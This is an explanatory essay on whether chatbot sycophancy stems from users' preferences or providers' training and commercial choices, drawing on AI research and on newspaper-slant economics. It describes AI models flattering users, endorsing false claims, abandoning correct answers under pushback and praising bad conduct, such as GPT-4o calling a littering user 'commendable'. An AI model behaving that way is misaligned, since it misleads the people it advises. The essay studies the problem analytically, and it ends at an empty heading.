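# Is AI sycophancy driven by users' demand or by providers' choices?

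## What sycophancy is, and what supply and demand mean here

In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its user more than the facts or an impartial judgement support. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which have learned from large amounts of text how to produce plausible replies. Sycophancy is common among them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that a chatbot about as sycophantic as the average model on the market gave 63% more arguments for what its user already leaned towards than against it.

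People disagree about why sycophancy is common. One explanation is that people like agreement and companies give them what they like. Another is that agreement comes from the companies' aims or from how they build their models, and would persist even if users' tastes were different. Economists would call the first explanation demand-side and the second supply-side, and they have spent two decades telling such explanations apart in the news industry. ChatGPT users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) are also divided. Some blame a by-product of training, some blame a deliberate attempt to increase engagement, and some blame users.

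### The forms of sycophancy

Agreeing with a user can be appropriate, as when the user says that Paris is the capital of France. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves the term "sycophancy" for inappropriate agreement, in which the model validates the user even though the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Measuring sycophancy then requires some idea of what the right answer would have been, which is easier to establish for some forms of sycophancy than for others.

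The simplest form of sycophancy is endorsing a false claim. In an example from *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a user writes that Nice is the capital of France, which anyone can check in an atlas. A sycophantic chatbot agrees, or gives the right answer and then abandons it when the user objects.

Much advice has no correct answer that can be looked up. Suppose someone deciding how many paid counting tasks to take on says she is leaning towards many. The chatbot mentions the good hourly pay and how easy the work is, but leaves out the boredom and the risk of feeling overwhelmed. Everything it says may be true, but the selection favours the choice she was leaning towards. Conlon and Schwardmann, whose experiment included this task, measure this tilt by comparing the considerations a chatbot raises for people who lean one way with those it raises for people who lean the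 other. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a more clear-cut test. The researcher asks for advice neutrally and notes the model's verdict, then asks again, stating the opposite preference but adding no argument. A reversed verdict counts as sycophancy. The test works well when the preference has no bearing on the answer, but less well when it does. For example, a chatbot that recommends a quiet holiday to someone who says he dislikes crowds is using relevant information.

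A third form of sycophancy is approving the user's conduct. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks whether he was wrong to leave his rubbish hanging from a tree branch in a park that had no bins. The human answer was yes, because visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o told him he was not wrong and called his intention to clean up "commendable". Cheng and colleagues treat this as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others. The same idea covers a less obvious failing, accepting a doubtful premise. If a user asks how to become more fearless after several bad falls and a near miss with a car, a model may give tips on fearlessness without suggesting that the fear is sensible.

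Flattery is unearned praise for a person or their work, as when a chatbot calls a middling poem brilliant because the user says she wrote it. An answer can flatter the user and still give accurate information. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, describes an MIT research group that distinguishes "numerical" sycophancy, in which the answer shifts towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which lies in tone and reassurance.

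A human sycophant flatters the powerful for gain. Some early writing on AI kept this motive in the definition. Ajeya Cotra, quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), described sycophants in 2021 as people who want to please you in the moment, whatever happens later. Later research has mostly dropped the motive. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) contrasts deliberate flattery by humans with flattery by chatbots, which emerges from their design, their training data and the goals their makers optimize for. In this usage, sycophancy is a pattern in a chatbot's answers, and any motive behind it would have to come from the people who use or make the chatbot.

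### How far studies measure the same thing

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by what the response concerns and whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. A response may concern the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (abilities or feelings). The table gives the number of papers on each of the eight resulting kinds; a paper can count under several.

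| | Checkable claims | Opinions and values | Abilities and character | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | Siding with the user's error (44) | Adopting the user's opinion (30) | Unwarranted praise (12) | Endorsing a reaction, warranted or not (11) |
| **Implicit** | Letting a false premise stand (11) | Selective evidence or framing (16) | Deference, lowered standards (1) | Comfort in place of unwelcome feedback (5) |

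Research has concentrated on factual errors, where sycophancy is easiest to score. This imbalance matters for the question of causes because hardly anyone wants to be given the wrong capital of France, but it is easy to imagine people wanting to hear that they behaved well. Even if a study of factual errors found no demand for agreement, we would still know little about demand for approval.

Model rankings also depend on the form of sycophancy tested. SycEval, which tests whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered. ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues' test for social sycophancy, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. According to Ye and colleagues, the two tests examine different behaviours, so the conflicting rankings need not mean that either test is faulty.

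They also surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or a related subject. Of these, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the researchers agreed much less on what it consists of. They rated 24 descriptions of behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and the statistical reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean that one expert's ratings could stand in for another's. The ratings did produce a stable order when averaged over the whole group, with abandoning a correct answer under pushback rated the most sycophantic. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while language that conveys deference, arguably a milder version of the same thing, scored 0.21.

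Of the respondents, 88.7% also agreed that sycophancy comes primarily from preference training, which adjusts a model to give the answers people prefer. And 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. These views are compatible, even though the first seems to blame companies and the second users. Companies choose to use preference training, and it is also how people's tastes reach the model.

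### How a chatbot gets its manner

The provider, the company that trains a chatbot and offers it to the public, shapes how it behaves in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and in doing so picks up how people argue, defer and flatter. The provider then trains it on examples of good answers, followed by preference training, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, judge the model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from those judgements to predict how much a rater would like any new answer, and the provider trains the chatbot to give answers with high predicted scores. Raters' liking is usually one signal among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and conformity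 with the company's written rules alongside whether users like the answer, and the company decides how much each one counts. After training, the provider adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that the provider can rewrite within hours. Users make the last adjustments through personality settings, their own instructions, and memory features that carry details from old conversations into new ones.

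### A test for the two explanations

A demand-side explanation attributes sycophancy to what users prefer or reward, while a supply-side explanation attributes it to the provider's aims, methods or errors. The way to tell them apart is to imagine changing one side while keeping the other fixed.

Suppose users suddenly preferred blunt correction, while the provider carried on as before, collecting ratings the same way and giving them the same weight. If the chatbot became blunter as the new ratings came in, users' preferences had been driving its behaviour. If it kept flattering users who no longer wanted it, the provider was the cause.

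In the reverse case, users keep their tastes and a provider with different aims and methods takes over the chatbot. A supply-side explanation predicts that the chatbot's level of agreement with users will change. A strict demand-side explanation predicts little lasting change, because the same users would push any provider back to roughly the same level through their ratings or by leaving.

The word "lasting" matters in that sentence because any provider can quickly make its chatbot curt by editing the system prompt. This is consistent with the demand explanation, since being able to remove sycophancy doesn't prove that the provider, rather than its users, was the reason for it. The more relevant evidence is whether the provider loses customers after the change and whether the change lasts.

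Both imagined changes may also turn out to matter. Suppose raters lean slightly towards agreeable answers and training magnifies that lean. Training would have nothing to magnify if raters had no lean, and only the slight lean would remain if training didn't magnify it. In such a case, we can't assign 60% of the sycophancy to users and 40% to the company, because the two causes multiply rather than add. We can still ask how much a realistic change on either side would alter the chatbot's behaviour, and that is probably the most useful form of the question.

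### Three things called demand

People who say that users "want" sycophancy may mean different things. The simplest is that users like agreement for its own sake. For example, someone enjoys a compliment, knows it is only a compliment, and would choose it again.

A user may instead want a good answer and mistake agreement for a sign of one. A person who is right more often than not has some reason to trust an adviser who reaches the same conclusions, but an adviser who merely echoes the user earns the same trust. We cannot tell from ratings alone whether users are making this mistake or simply like agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for example, participants judged an agreeable chatbot's answers to be of higher quality, but they may have been misled, pleased, or both.

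Some people reward in the moment what they would reject on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. They model users of online platforms as having an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever comes next, and a reflective self, which looks ahead, and they treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, similarly distinguish between what people say they want from AI and what they prefer while using it.

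The three kinds of demand should respond differently to interventions. If users can reliably see which answers are wrong, demand based on a mistake about quality should shrink. If users choose in advance how the assistant talks to them, outside any particular conversation, those with divided preferences should pick a franker manner than the one they reward with a thumbs-up. Demand from users who simply like agreement should persist in both cases.

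Tastes also differ from person to person. Economists call the level of agreement a user likes best the user's ideal point, though someone with divided preferences has, in effect, two. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, one default personality could not fit every preference. A provider's profit-maximizing level of agreement, the one that would earn it the most, depends on how ideal points vary among its customers. A provider may hit that level, miss it by accident, or depart from it on purpose.

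### Three kinds of supply-side cause

Economists speak of an owner's aims when the owner deliberately departs from the most profitable choice. A newspaper owner may give up some profit to promote a political party. The head of an AI company might likewise believe that an assistant should be encouraging, regardless of what customers would pay for. Such aims can equally work against sycophancy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, includes avoiding sycophancy among the intended behaviours. It also includes a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. Published aims are weak evidence of what a company actually does.

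Commercial strategy is harder to separate from demand, because making a chatbot agreeable is profitable only if users respond to it. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between making users better off, with the company sharing in the gain, and extracting value from them. A provider that makes users better off by matching their considered tastes is serving demand and adds little of its own. But some providers may lengthen sessions by exploiting users' passing impulses, at the users' expense. A more patient company with the same customers might not do this, so to that extent the cause lies on the supply side.

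The remaining possibility is that nobody chose sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the Model Spec that training can inadvertently teach a model behaviour that goes against the rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examine one way this could happen with no user or human rater involved. Developers sometimes have a second AI model grade the answers during training, and if it is instructed to reward "supportiveness" or "empathy", it may score validation above a needed correction. Sycophancy can also be a by-product of what users actually like. A thumbs-up button records what pleased someone at that moment. A well-meaning company that treats those clicks as a measure of quality has misread its users, but it is still responding to a preference they have.

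### Why look at newspapers

Economists faced the same problem when they studied slant, a news outlet's systematic tilt toward one political side in what it reports or how it words it. A conservative town often has a conservative newspaper, but that match alone doesn't show whether the newspaper is following its readers or its owner. Because readers differ from town to town and one owner may hold newspapers in many towns, researchers can compare newspapers that share an owner but serve different readers, and newspapers with similar readers but different owners. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro did this with American dailies, and it comes close to making the imagined changes above in real cases. For chatbots, users take the place of readers and providers take the place of owners. The analogy is imperfect because a handful of providers serve most of the world, which leaves few owners to compare,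 and because a chatbot can lean left for one user and right for the next within the same minute, while a newspaper prints one edition for the whole town.

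## Why news outlets slant: theories about readers, journalists and owners

A newspaper can slant a story without printing anything false. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) gives the hypothetical example of a rise in the official unemployment rate from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate but not the old one, and quotes an economist who blames the government. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", reports a rise of just 0.2 percentage points without giving the rate itself, and quotes an optimistic stock-market strategist. Economists have proposed several explanations for slant, and they disagree about how a new competitor would affect it.

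### Readers who enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that readers like news that fits what they already believe, but also dislike heavy slant. In their model, a reader's satisfaction falls with the square of the distance between the report and his belief, and also with the square of the distance between the report and the facts. The report he likes best is then a weighted average:

report = w × the reader's belief + (1 − w) × the facts

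The weight w that a reader's favourite story gives to his expectations lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger the more he cares about confirmation. If he expected unemployment to rise by 0.6 points, it rose by 0.2, and w is one half, his favourite story leaves the impression of a 0.4-point rise. For readers who want only information, w is zero, and a newspaper that serves them has no reason to slant.

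In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, if everyone in town holds the same belief, a monopoly newspaper prints the report its readers like best and charges as much as they will pay. When a second newspaper opens, both print the same slanted story and the price collapses, but the news is no more accurate. Mullainathan and Shleifer think this could happen in foreign reporting, since people in one country often share a view of another.

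The results change when readers disagree. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from −1 on the left to +1 on the right, with the facts at 0 and w still one half. A monopoly newspaper reports 0, unless beliefs are so far apart that it does better to give up some readers. Two competing newspapers slant in opposite directions, and further than any reader wants. The right-wing newspaper slants as if its readers believed +1.5 and so reports +0.75, although even the most right-wing reader would prefer +0.5. The newspapers move apart because similar newspapers have to undercut each other's prices, while newspapers that are far apart can both charge more. Up to a point, this outweighs the loss of readers in the middle. If both had to charge the same fixed price, they would lose readers by moving apart and gain nothing.

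So even where readers' tastes cause all the slant, a newspaper's position can be a poor guide to the positions its readers prefer. A reader who buys both newspapers still gets all the facts, because one leaves out the good news and the other leaves out the bad. This is true only because newspapers in the model omit facts and never invent them.

### Readers who want the truth

Slant can arise even when nobody prefers slanted news. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005), readers want only accurate news, but they can't directly observe an outlet's quality. They judge it by its reports, and an implausible report counts against it. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably wonder whether the newspaper is reliable.

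Suppose that one of two things is true, L or R. A reader gives L a probability of 80%, and thinks it equally likely that the outlet is good or poor. A good outlet is always right, while a poor one is right 60% of the time. The reader therefore expects a good outlet to report L 80% of the time. A poor outlet reports L in 60% of the cases where L is true and in 40% of the cases where it isn't, which comes to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. Since L is the more typical report of a good outlet, reading it raises the reader's belief that the outlet is good:

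0.80 / (0.80 + 0.56) ≈ 59%

A good outlet reports R only 20% of the time and a poor one 44%, so a report of R lowers that belief:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.44) ≈ 31%

The reader here wants the truth and reasons correctly from what he knows, yet he rewards the outlet for agreeing with him.

A low-quality outlet that cares about its reputation will hold back some of what it finds. Gentzkow and Shapiro derive this result for outlets whose reports are more reliable than the reader's own opinion. For example, a low-quality outlet that is right 90% of the time would report L 74% of the time if it were honest, compared with 80% for a good outlet. When readers never learn the truth, its best strategy is to close that gap by reporting L in 23% of the cases where its own information points to R. This harms readers who wrongly believe L, because when R is true, the outlet now reports it only 69% of the time,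 down from 90%. The outlet can lose too, because readers would pay more for news they knew to be honest.

An outlet has less reason to slant its reports if readers will later learn the truth. In the example with the 60% outlet, suppose the reader discovers that R was true. If the outlet reported R, his belief that it is good rises to 62.5%. If it reported L, he knows that it is poor. Slant should therefore be rare on subjects where events soon reveal the truth, and more common in reports on a distant war or the effects of a tax.

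Gentzkow and Shapiro offer some evidence for this. When American weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Weather may be a special case, since people plan their day around the forecast and want it to be right. Sport is a better test, because fans presumably enjoy reading that their team will win. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the predictions that *New York Times* sports editors made between 1994 and 2000 with the betting odds. The editors picked the New York Giants more often than the average team and the New York Jets less often, and showed no overall favouritism towards the home teams. That counts against the idea that outlets slant simply because readers like pleasant news, although a newspaper with a national readership has less reason than most to please local fans.

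The two theories make opposite predictions about competition. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, each independent rival is another way for the truth to come out, so more rivals mean less slant. If one owner holds all the outlets, adding another changes nothing, because it will repeat what the first one reported. The prediction is less clear when readers hold opposing beliefs. They may split into two audiences, each with an outlet that slants toward its beliefs, but the model also allows outcomes in which both outlets are honest.

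People's opinions of a news outlet, like their ratings of chatbots, fit both theories. In a survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15% of liberals. The pattern was reversed for National Public Radio.

A similar problem occurs inside firms. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, asks why subordinates tell their bosses what the bosses already think. As the blog Overcoming Bias explains the model in *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to know some number, such as the best setting for part of a design. Her employee can produce a good estimate if he works at it, and she has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can reward him only for coming close to hers. This gives him a reason to work, since a careful estimate will usually be closer to hers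 than a careless one, but also a reason to shift his answer towards what he thinks she believes.

The boss doesn't want flattery but gets it because of how she measures her worker's performance. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop incentives based on such measures and keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

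### Journalists, owners and governments

*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a survey of these theories, models an owner with political aims. Readers know that his outlet slants the news, but they still learn something from it, so it still sways them. In this model, competition between two outlets eliminates slant, even if both owners have the same politics. Readers want accurate news and choose the less slanted outlet, so either owner can win the whole audience by slanting slightly less than the other, and both reduce their slant until none is left.

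In *Persistent Media Bias*, Baron (2004) doubts that owners' views explain much of the slant in US news, since most large news organizations there belong to corporations under pressure to maximize profits. He argues that such a corporation would tolerate slant that arises from the terms on which it hires journalists.

Suppose a journalist is investigating whether a food is dangerous. A warning is more likely to make the front page than an all-clear, and front-page stories can lead to television appearances and book contracts. A journalist will therefore accept a lower wage from a newspaper that lets her exaggerate. Readers know she may be exaggerating and rely less on her warnings, so the newspaper has to lower its price. It will still allow the slant if it saves more on wages than it loses in revenue.

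In one of Baron's examples, the danger is real 10% of the time, and an investigation detects a real danger 90% of the time. Honest journalists would print warnings in 9% of cases, all of them correct. But if the career rewards are large, the newspaper profits most by letting its journalists turn about 41% of their all-clear findings into warnings. By Baron's formulas, warnings then appear in 46% of cases, and only about one in five is correct. The newspaper's price drops from about 16 to 7 in the model's units, but its wage costs fall so far that profit rises from about 0.7 to 1.3. If the career rewards are small, the newspaper profits most by allowing no slant.

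A more honest rival doesn't necessarily end this. It can charge more for reliable news while the slanted newspaper stays cheap, and both can make a profit. In another of Baron's examples, one newspaper permits no slant and its competitor lets journalists turn 63% of all-clear findings into warnings, which makes average slant higher than it would be with a single newspaper. The readers who fear the danger most choose the alarmist newspaper, because false alarms bother them less. The slant here comes from journalists' ambitions, but differences among readers help keep it in the market.

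Pressure can also come from outside the news organization. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a government that uses cash or favourable policies to get outlets to hide bad news. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos recorded his bribes, and those to the media were about a hundred times larger than those to judges and politicians. In Italy, the Fiat group controlled two of the top three national newspapers until 2003, and it stood to gain from a policy of limiting car imports from Asia.

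A government that wants to keep voters uninformed must silence every outlet, because one honest outlet is enough to inform them. Any outlet that broke the silence would have the story to itself, so the government must pay each one what it would earn from an exclusive. If an exclusive is worth 10 to an outlet, and the government has to spend 2 for every 1 the outlet receives because covert favours are costly to arrange, silence costs 20 per outlet. A government that values staying in office at 110 would pay to silence five outlets, but if there were six it would pay none of them. Having more independent outlets therefore protects the press, as do rules that make it harder to pass favours to them.

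Besley and Prat also compare 88 countries. Where the state held a large share of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. They warn against reading this as cause and effect. Long tenure might itself lead to state ownership, since a ruler who stays for decades has more time to acquire newspapers.

If governments or the politics of journalists were important causes of slant across a whole country, the average slant of its newspapers should differ from the slant that would sell best. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) tested this prediction on American daily newspapers in *What Drives Media Slant*.

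### From newspapers to chatbots

Each theory has a possible counterpart in chatbots, though some of the parallels are loose.

| Theory | Cause of slant | Effect of more competition | Counterpart in chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullainathan and Shleifer | Readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed | Lower prices; the same slant if readers agree, more if they differ | Users who like agreement for its own sake |
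| Gentzkow and Shapiro on reputation | Readers judge quality by what they already believe | Less slant, if the rivals are independent | Users who take agreement as a sign of a good answer |
| Prendergast | A boss can judge work only against her own opinion | Outside the theory | Raters who can't check an answer and compare it with their own view |
| Gentzkow and colleagues on owners | An owner gives up profit for influence | Less slant | A provider with political aims |
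| Baron | Journalists accept lower pay for the freedom to slant | Slant survives and may increase | Staff who shape a model to suit their own views or careers |
| Besley and Prat | A government pays outlets for silence | Silence costs more, so it is less likely | A government that pays a provider to leave something out |

The parallels are weakest for owners, journalists and governments, because each would push the news in one direction regardless of the reader, while sycophancy changes direction with the user. A company that wanted to spread conservative views would be unlikely to build a chatbot that agrees with socialists. If providers cause sycophancy, the reason is more likely to be a commercial strategy or a fault in training, and theories of news explain little about slant that nobody intended. Prendergast's model comes closest, because the firm in it wants honest reports but its own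 reward system leads to shaded ones.

The theory that outlets slant because readers enjoy agreement also needs some adjustment for chatbots. A newspaper with one slant in a divided town leaves rivals free to attract the readers who disagree with it, but a chatbot that tilts separately for each user does not. Rival providers then have less reason to adopt different slants, and two equally sycophantic chatbots might look identical in a comparison of their average political lean. Newspaper readers can offset slant by reading both papers, but someone who consults two chatbots that both lean his way may get the same omissions twice.

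This makes it less likely that rival AI providers will correct each other's errors. A newspaper can expose a competitor's mistake because both cover the same events in public. Rival providers can't see a user's private conversation, so the user has to take the question to another chatbot, whose provider has the same incentive to make it agree with him.

The reputation theory's prediction about later evidence applies better to chatbots. If a chatbot approves faulty code, the user finds out when the program crashes. If it wrongly tells him he was right in a quarrel with his sister, he may never find out. The theory therefore predicts more sycophancy about quarrels than about code. But the theory that people simply enjoy agreement predicts the same thing if people care more about being right in a quarrel than about being right in their code.

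## How Gentzkow and Shapiro separated readers' tastes from owners' views

The Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, has long limited how many outlets one company may own, partly because it assumes that owners shape the views their outlets express. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro tested that assumption on American daily newspapers. They estimated the slant that would maximize each newspaper's profit, given its potential readers' politics, and compared it with the newspaper's actual slant. The two should be close if newspapers follow their readers, but if an owner imposes his politics, all his newspapers should differ from their profit-maximizing slants in the same direction.

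### A slant index built from politicians' phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro needed a measure of slant that a computer could apply to hundreds of newspapers. They compared each newspaper's wording with that of members of Congress. For example, opponents of the federal tax on inherited wealth call it the "death tax", because "estate tax" sounds like something only the rich pay. In 2005, members of Congress used the two phrases this many times:

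| | "Death tax" | "Estate tax" |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 365 | 46 |
| Democrats | 35 | 195 |

In the same year, the *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the ratio in the more conservative *Washington Times* was only 1.3. The parties also used different terms when debating Social Security, the public pension system. A Republican consultant advised candidates to say "personal accounts" and never "private accounts". According to slides by Gentzkow and Shapiro, Republicans in Congress said "personal account" 184 times and "private account" 5 times, while Democrats said "personal account" 48 times and "private account" 542 times.

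To find such phrases automatically, Gentzkow and Shapiro counted how often each party used every two- and three-word phrase in the 2005 *Congressional Record*, the transcript of debates in Congress. They dropped phrases that newspapers hardly ever print, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and phrases that newspapers print constantly. They kept the 500 two-word and 500 three-word phrases from the rest that best distinguished the parties. Their statistic gives higher scores to phrases that are common and used much more by one party. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have given high scores to phrases that one Republican said once.

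They then worked out what each phrase reveals about a speaker. As a measure of a politician's ideology, they took George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in the politician's state or district in 2004. For each phrase they fitted a straight line, with intercept a and slope b, that relates the politician's ideology to how often he uses the phrase. A newspaper's score is the ideology that best fits its own use of the 1,000 phrases:

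slant = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

Here f is the phrase's share of the newspaper's total uses of the 1,000 phrases, and the sums run over all 1,000 phrases. A phrase that both parties use equally has a slope of zero and adds nothing to the sums. A score of 0.47 means the newspaper's language resembles that of a member of Congress from a district where Bush won 47% of the vote.

Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated this score for 433 newspapers, which had 74% of the country's daily circulation. They tried to count only news stories that the newspapers had written themselves, but the databases didn't separate these perfectly. When they checked seven of the phrases by hand, 71% of the uses were in such stories and 22% were in clear or possible opinion pieces. For "death tax", only 47% of the uses were in the newspapers' own news stories.

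The index shows whether one newspaper is to the left or right of another, but not whether either is neutral. It also reflects the topics a newspaper covers, not just its wording. The Republican list includes "Grand Ole Opry", a country music show in Nashville, and the Democratic list includes "Rosa Parks". Gentzkow and Shapiro dropped the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, because its frequent use of "African American" put its score more than 13 standard deviations from the average. So a newspaper's score may partly reflect who lives in its town and what happens there.

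### What readers prefer

The next step was to estimate which slant would sell best. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the value a household gets from a newspaper is:

value = general appeal − γ × (slant − ideal point)² + household's own taste

The household reads the newspaper if this value is above zero. General appeal covers everything apart from slant, such as the sports pages. The number γ measures how much readers dislike a mismatch, and because the distance is squared, a mismatch twice as large does four times the damage. Everyone in a zip code, a small postal area, has the same ideal point:

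ideal point = α + β × Republican share of the zip code

If β is positive, more Republican areas want more conservative news.

Gentzkow and Shapiro compared newspapers' sales across zip codes within a single market, meaning a metropolitan area or county. They could have learned little about γ or β from the total sales of conservative and liberal newspapers, since a newspaper may sell well because it is cheap or well written. Suppose a conservative newspaper reaches 30% of households in a Republican suburb and 20% in a Democratic suburb of the same city, while a liberal newspaper does the reverse. Quality can't explain this pattern, because each newspaper is equally good in both suburbs. Each newspaper's slant is also the same in both, so it doesn't matter if the newspapers chose their slant to suit the city as a whole. The suburbs may still differ in income, education or race, so Gentzkow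 and Shapiro adjusted for these.

They had suitable circulation figures for 290 newspapers, giving 16,043 combinations of newspaper and zip code. Voting results weren't available by zip code, so they measured local politics by the share of political donations that went to Republicans. They left out zip codes with fewer than 20 donors. Donors are richer and older than their neighbours, but so are newspaper readers. In California, where they could compare this measure with party registration, the correlation was 0.65.

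Conservative newspapers sold relatively better in the more Republican zip codes of the same market. Readership also tended to peak where a newspaper's slant suited the zip code, though this pattern was noisier. The published coefficients imply that readers prefer a slant of about 0.42 in a zip code where all donations go to Democrats, and about 0.48 where all go to Republicans. That difference of about 0.06 is roughly the gap in slant between the *Washington Post* and the *Washington Times*.

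Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that every copy sold earns the same amount, so the profit-maximizing slant is the one that attracts the most readers. They estimate that moving one standard deviation (about 0.04) away from that slant would cost the average newspaper 18% of its variable profit, which is revenue minus the costs that rise with each copy.

These estimates correct for errors in the slant index, which would otherwise make the effect of slant on sales look smaller than it is. If the scores were pure noise, for example, they would be unrelated to sales even if readers cared a great deal about slant. To make the correction, Gentzkow and Shapiro used an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by shifting the suspected cause. They chose the Republican vote in a newspaper's home market, because newspapers from Republican markets tend to be more conservative and miscounted phrases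 don't affect how people vote. They could therefore check whether newspapers from Republican markets sell relatively better in Republican zip codes, and scale the result by how much more conservative those newspapers are.

With the instrument, the coefficient that links slant and local politics rose from 9.4 to 24.7, a factor of 2.6. Gentzkow and Shapiro had expected a factor of about 2.7, given their estimate of the noise in the index. The instrument also guards against the possibility that a newspaper's sales cause its slant, as when a newspaper with loyal readers in Republican suburbs moves right to please them. But the instrument could mislead if newspapers from Republican markets appeal to Republican suburbs for reasons other than slant, such as better coverage of hunting or church events.

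### What newspapers choose

Gentzkow and Shapiro describe a newspaper's actual slant with a second equation:

slant = ρ0 + ρ1 × profit-maximizing slant + owner effect

A newspaper that seeks only profit has ρ0 = 0, ρ1 = 1 and no owner effect, so its slant equals the profit-maximizing level. Suppose that level is 0.45 in one town and 0.47 in another. An owner who wants only profit chooses those slants, while an owner who adds a personal tilt of 0.02 to the right chooses 0.47 and 0.49. If ρ1 were one half, the difference between the towns would shrink from 0.02 to 0.01, because the newspapers would respond only partly to their readers. A ρ0 other than zero would add the same amount to every newspaper's slant, whoever owned it.

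In a 2007 version of the study, Gentzkow and Shapiro derive a similar equation by assuming that an owner cares about both money and politics. His best choice is a weighted average of the profit-maximizing slant and the slant he prefers. The more he earns from each reader, the more weight the profit-maximizing slant gets.

Researchers can't observe an owner's preferred slant, but they can check whether its newspapers resemble each other. If Gannett, the largest chain in the sample with 91 newspapers, pushed its editors to the right, its newspapers should all be more conservative than one would expect from their local readers. Of the 429 newspapers in this part of the study, 346 shared an owner with at least one other. Many chains served very different towns. The New York Times Company, for instance, owned newspapers in Sarasota, Florida, where Bush won 54% of the vote, and in Spartanburg,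 South Carolina, where he won 67%.

Chains tend to buy newspapers near one another, and newspapers in one state cover many of the same events. Co-owned newspapers could therefore have similar slants even if their owners never interfered. Gentzkow and Shapiro found a correlation of 0.29 between a newspaper's slant and the average slant of other newspapers with the same owner. Once they adjusted for the local vote and the state, the correlation fell to 0.09, which is small enough to be due to chance.

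### Readers explain more than owners

The main estimates are as follows. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual slant of the average newspaper | 0.473 | 0.002 |
| Profit-maximizing slant of the average newspaper | 0.460 | 0.005 |
| Share of variation in measured slant within states due to readers' politics | 22% | 4 points |
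| Share due to owners | 4% | 5 points |

The average newspaper was slightly to the right of its profit-maximizing level. The gap of 0.013 is too large to be sampling error, but it is only about a third of a standard deviation. Since the lost profit grows with the square of the distance, a gap of this size would cost roughly 2% of variable profit. This counts against the popular claim that liberal journalists pull American newspapers far to the left of what their readers want.

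Slant rose by about 0.015 for every 10-percentage-point increase in the Republican share of the vote in a newspaper's market. Across the country, the local vote explained just under 20% of the variation in measured slant. The relationship was about as strong among newspapers with the same owner, and comparing those newspapers is close to the thought experiment of changing the customers while keeping the provider fixed. For example, the New York Times Company owned newspapers in both Spartanburg and Sarasota, and the relationship predicts that the Spartanburg one would be about 0.02, or half a standard deviation, to the right of the other.

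The estimated owner effect was not statistically significant, and Gentzkow and Shapiro could reject the hypothesis that owners and readers explain equal shares. Newspapers whose owners or executives gave more to Republicans were also not more conservative. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Supplement to "What Drives Media Slant?"* (2010), which adjusts for the local vote, the newspapers of companies that gave more to Republicans even leaned slightly left, though the analysis covered only eight companies.

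### Could something else explain the match with readers?

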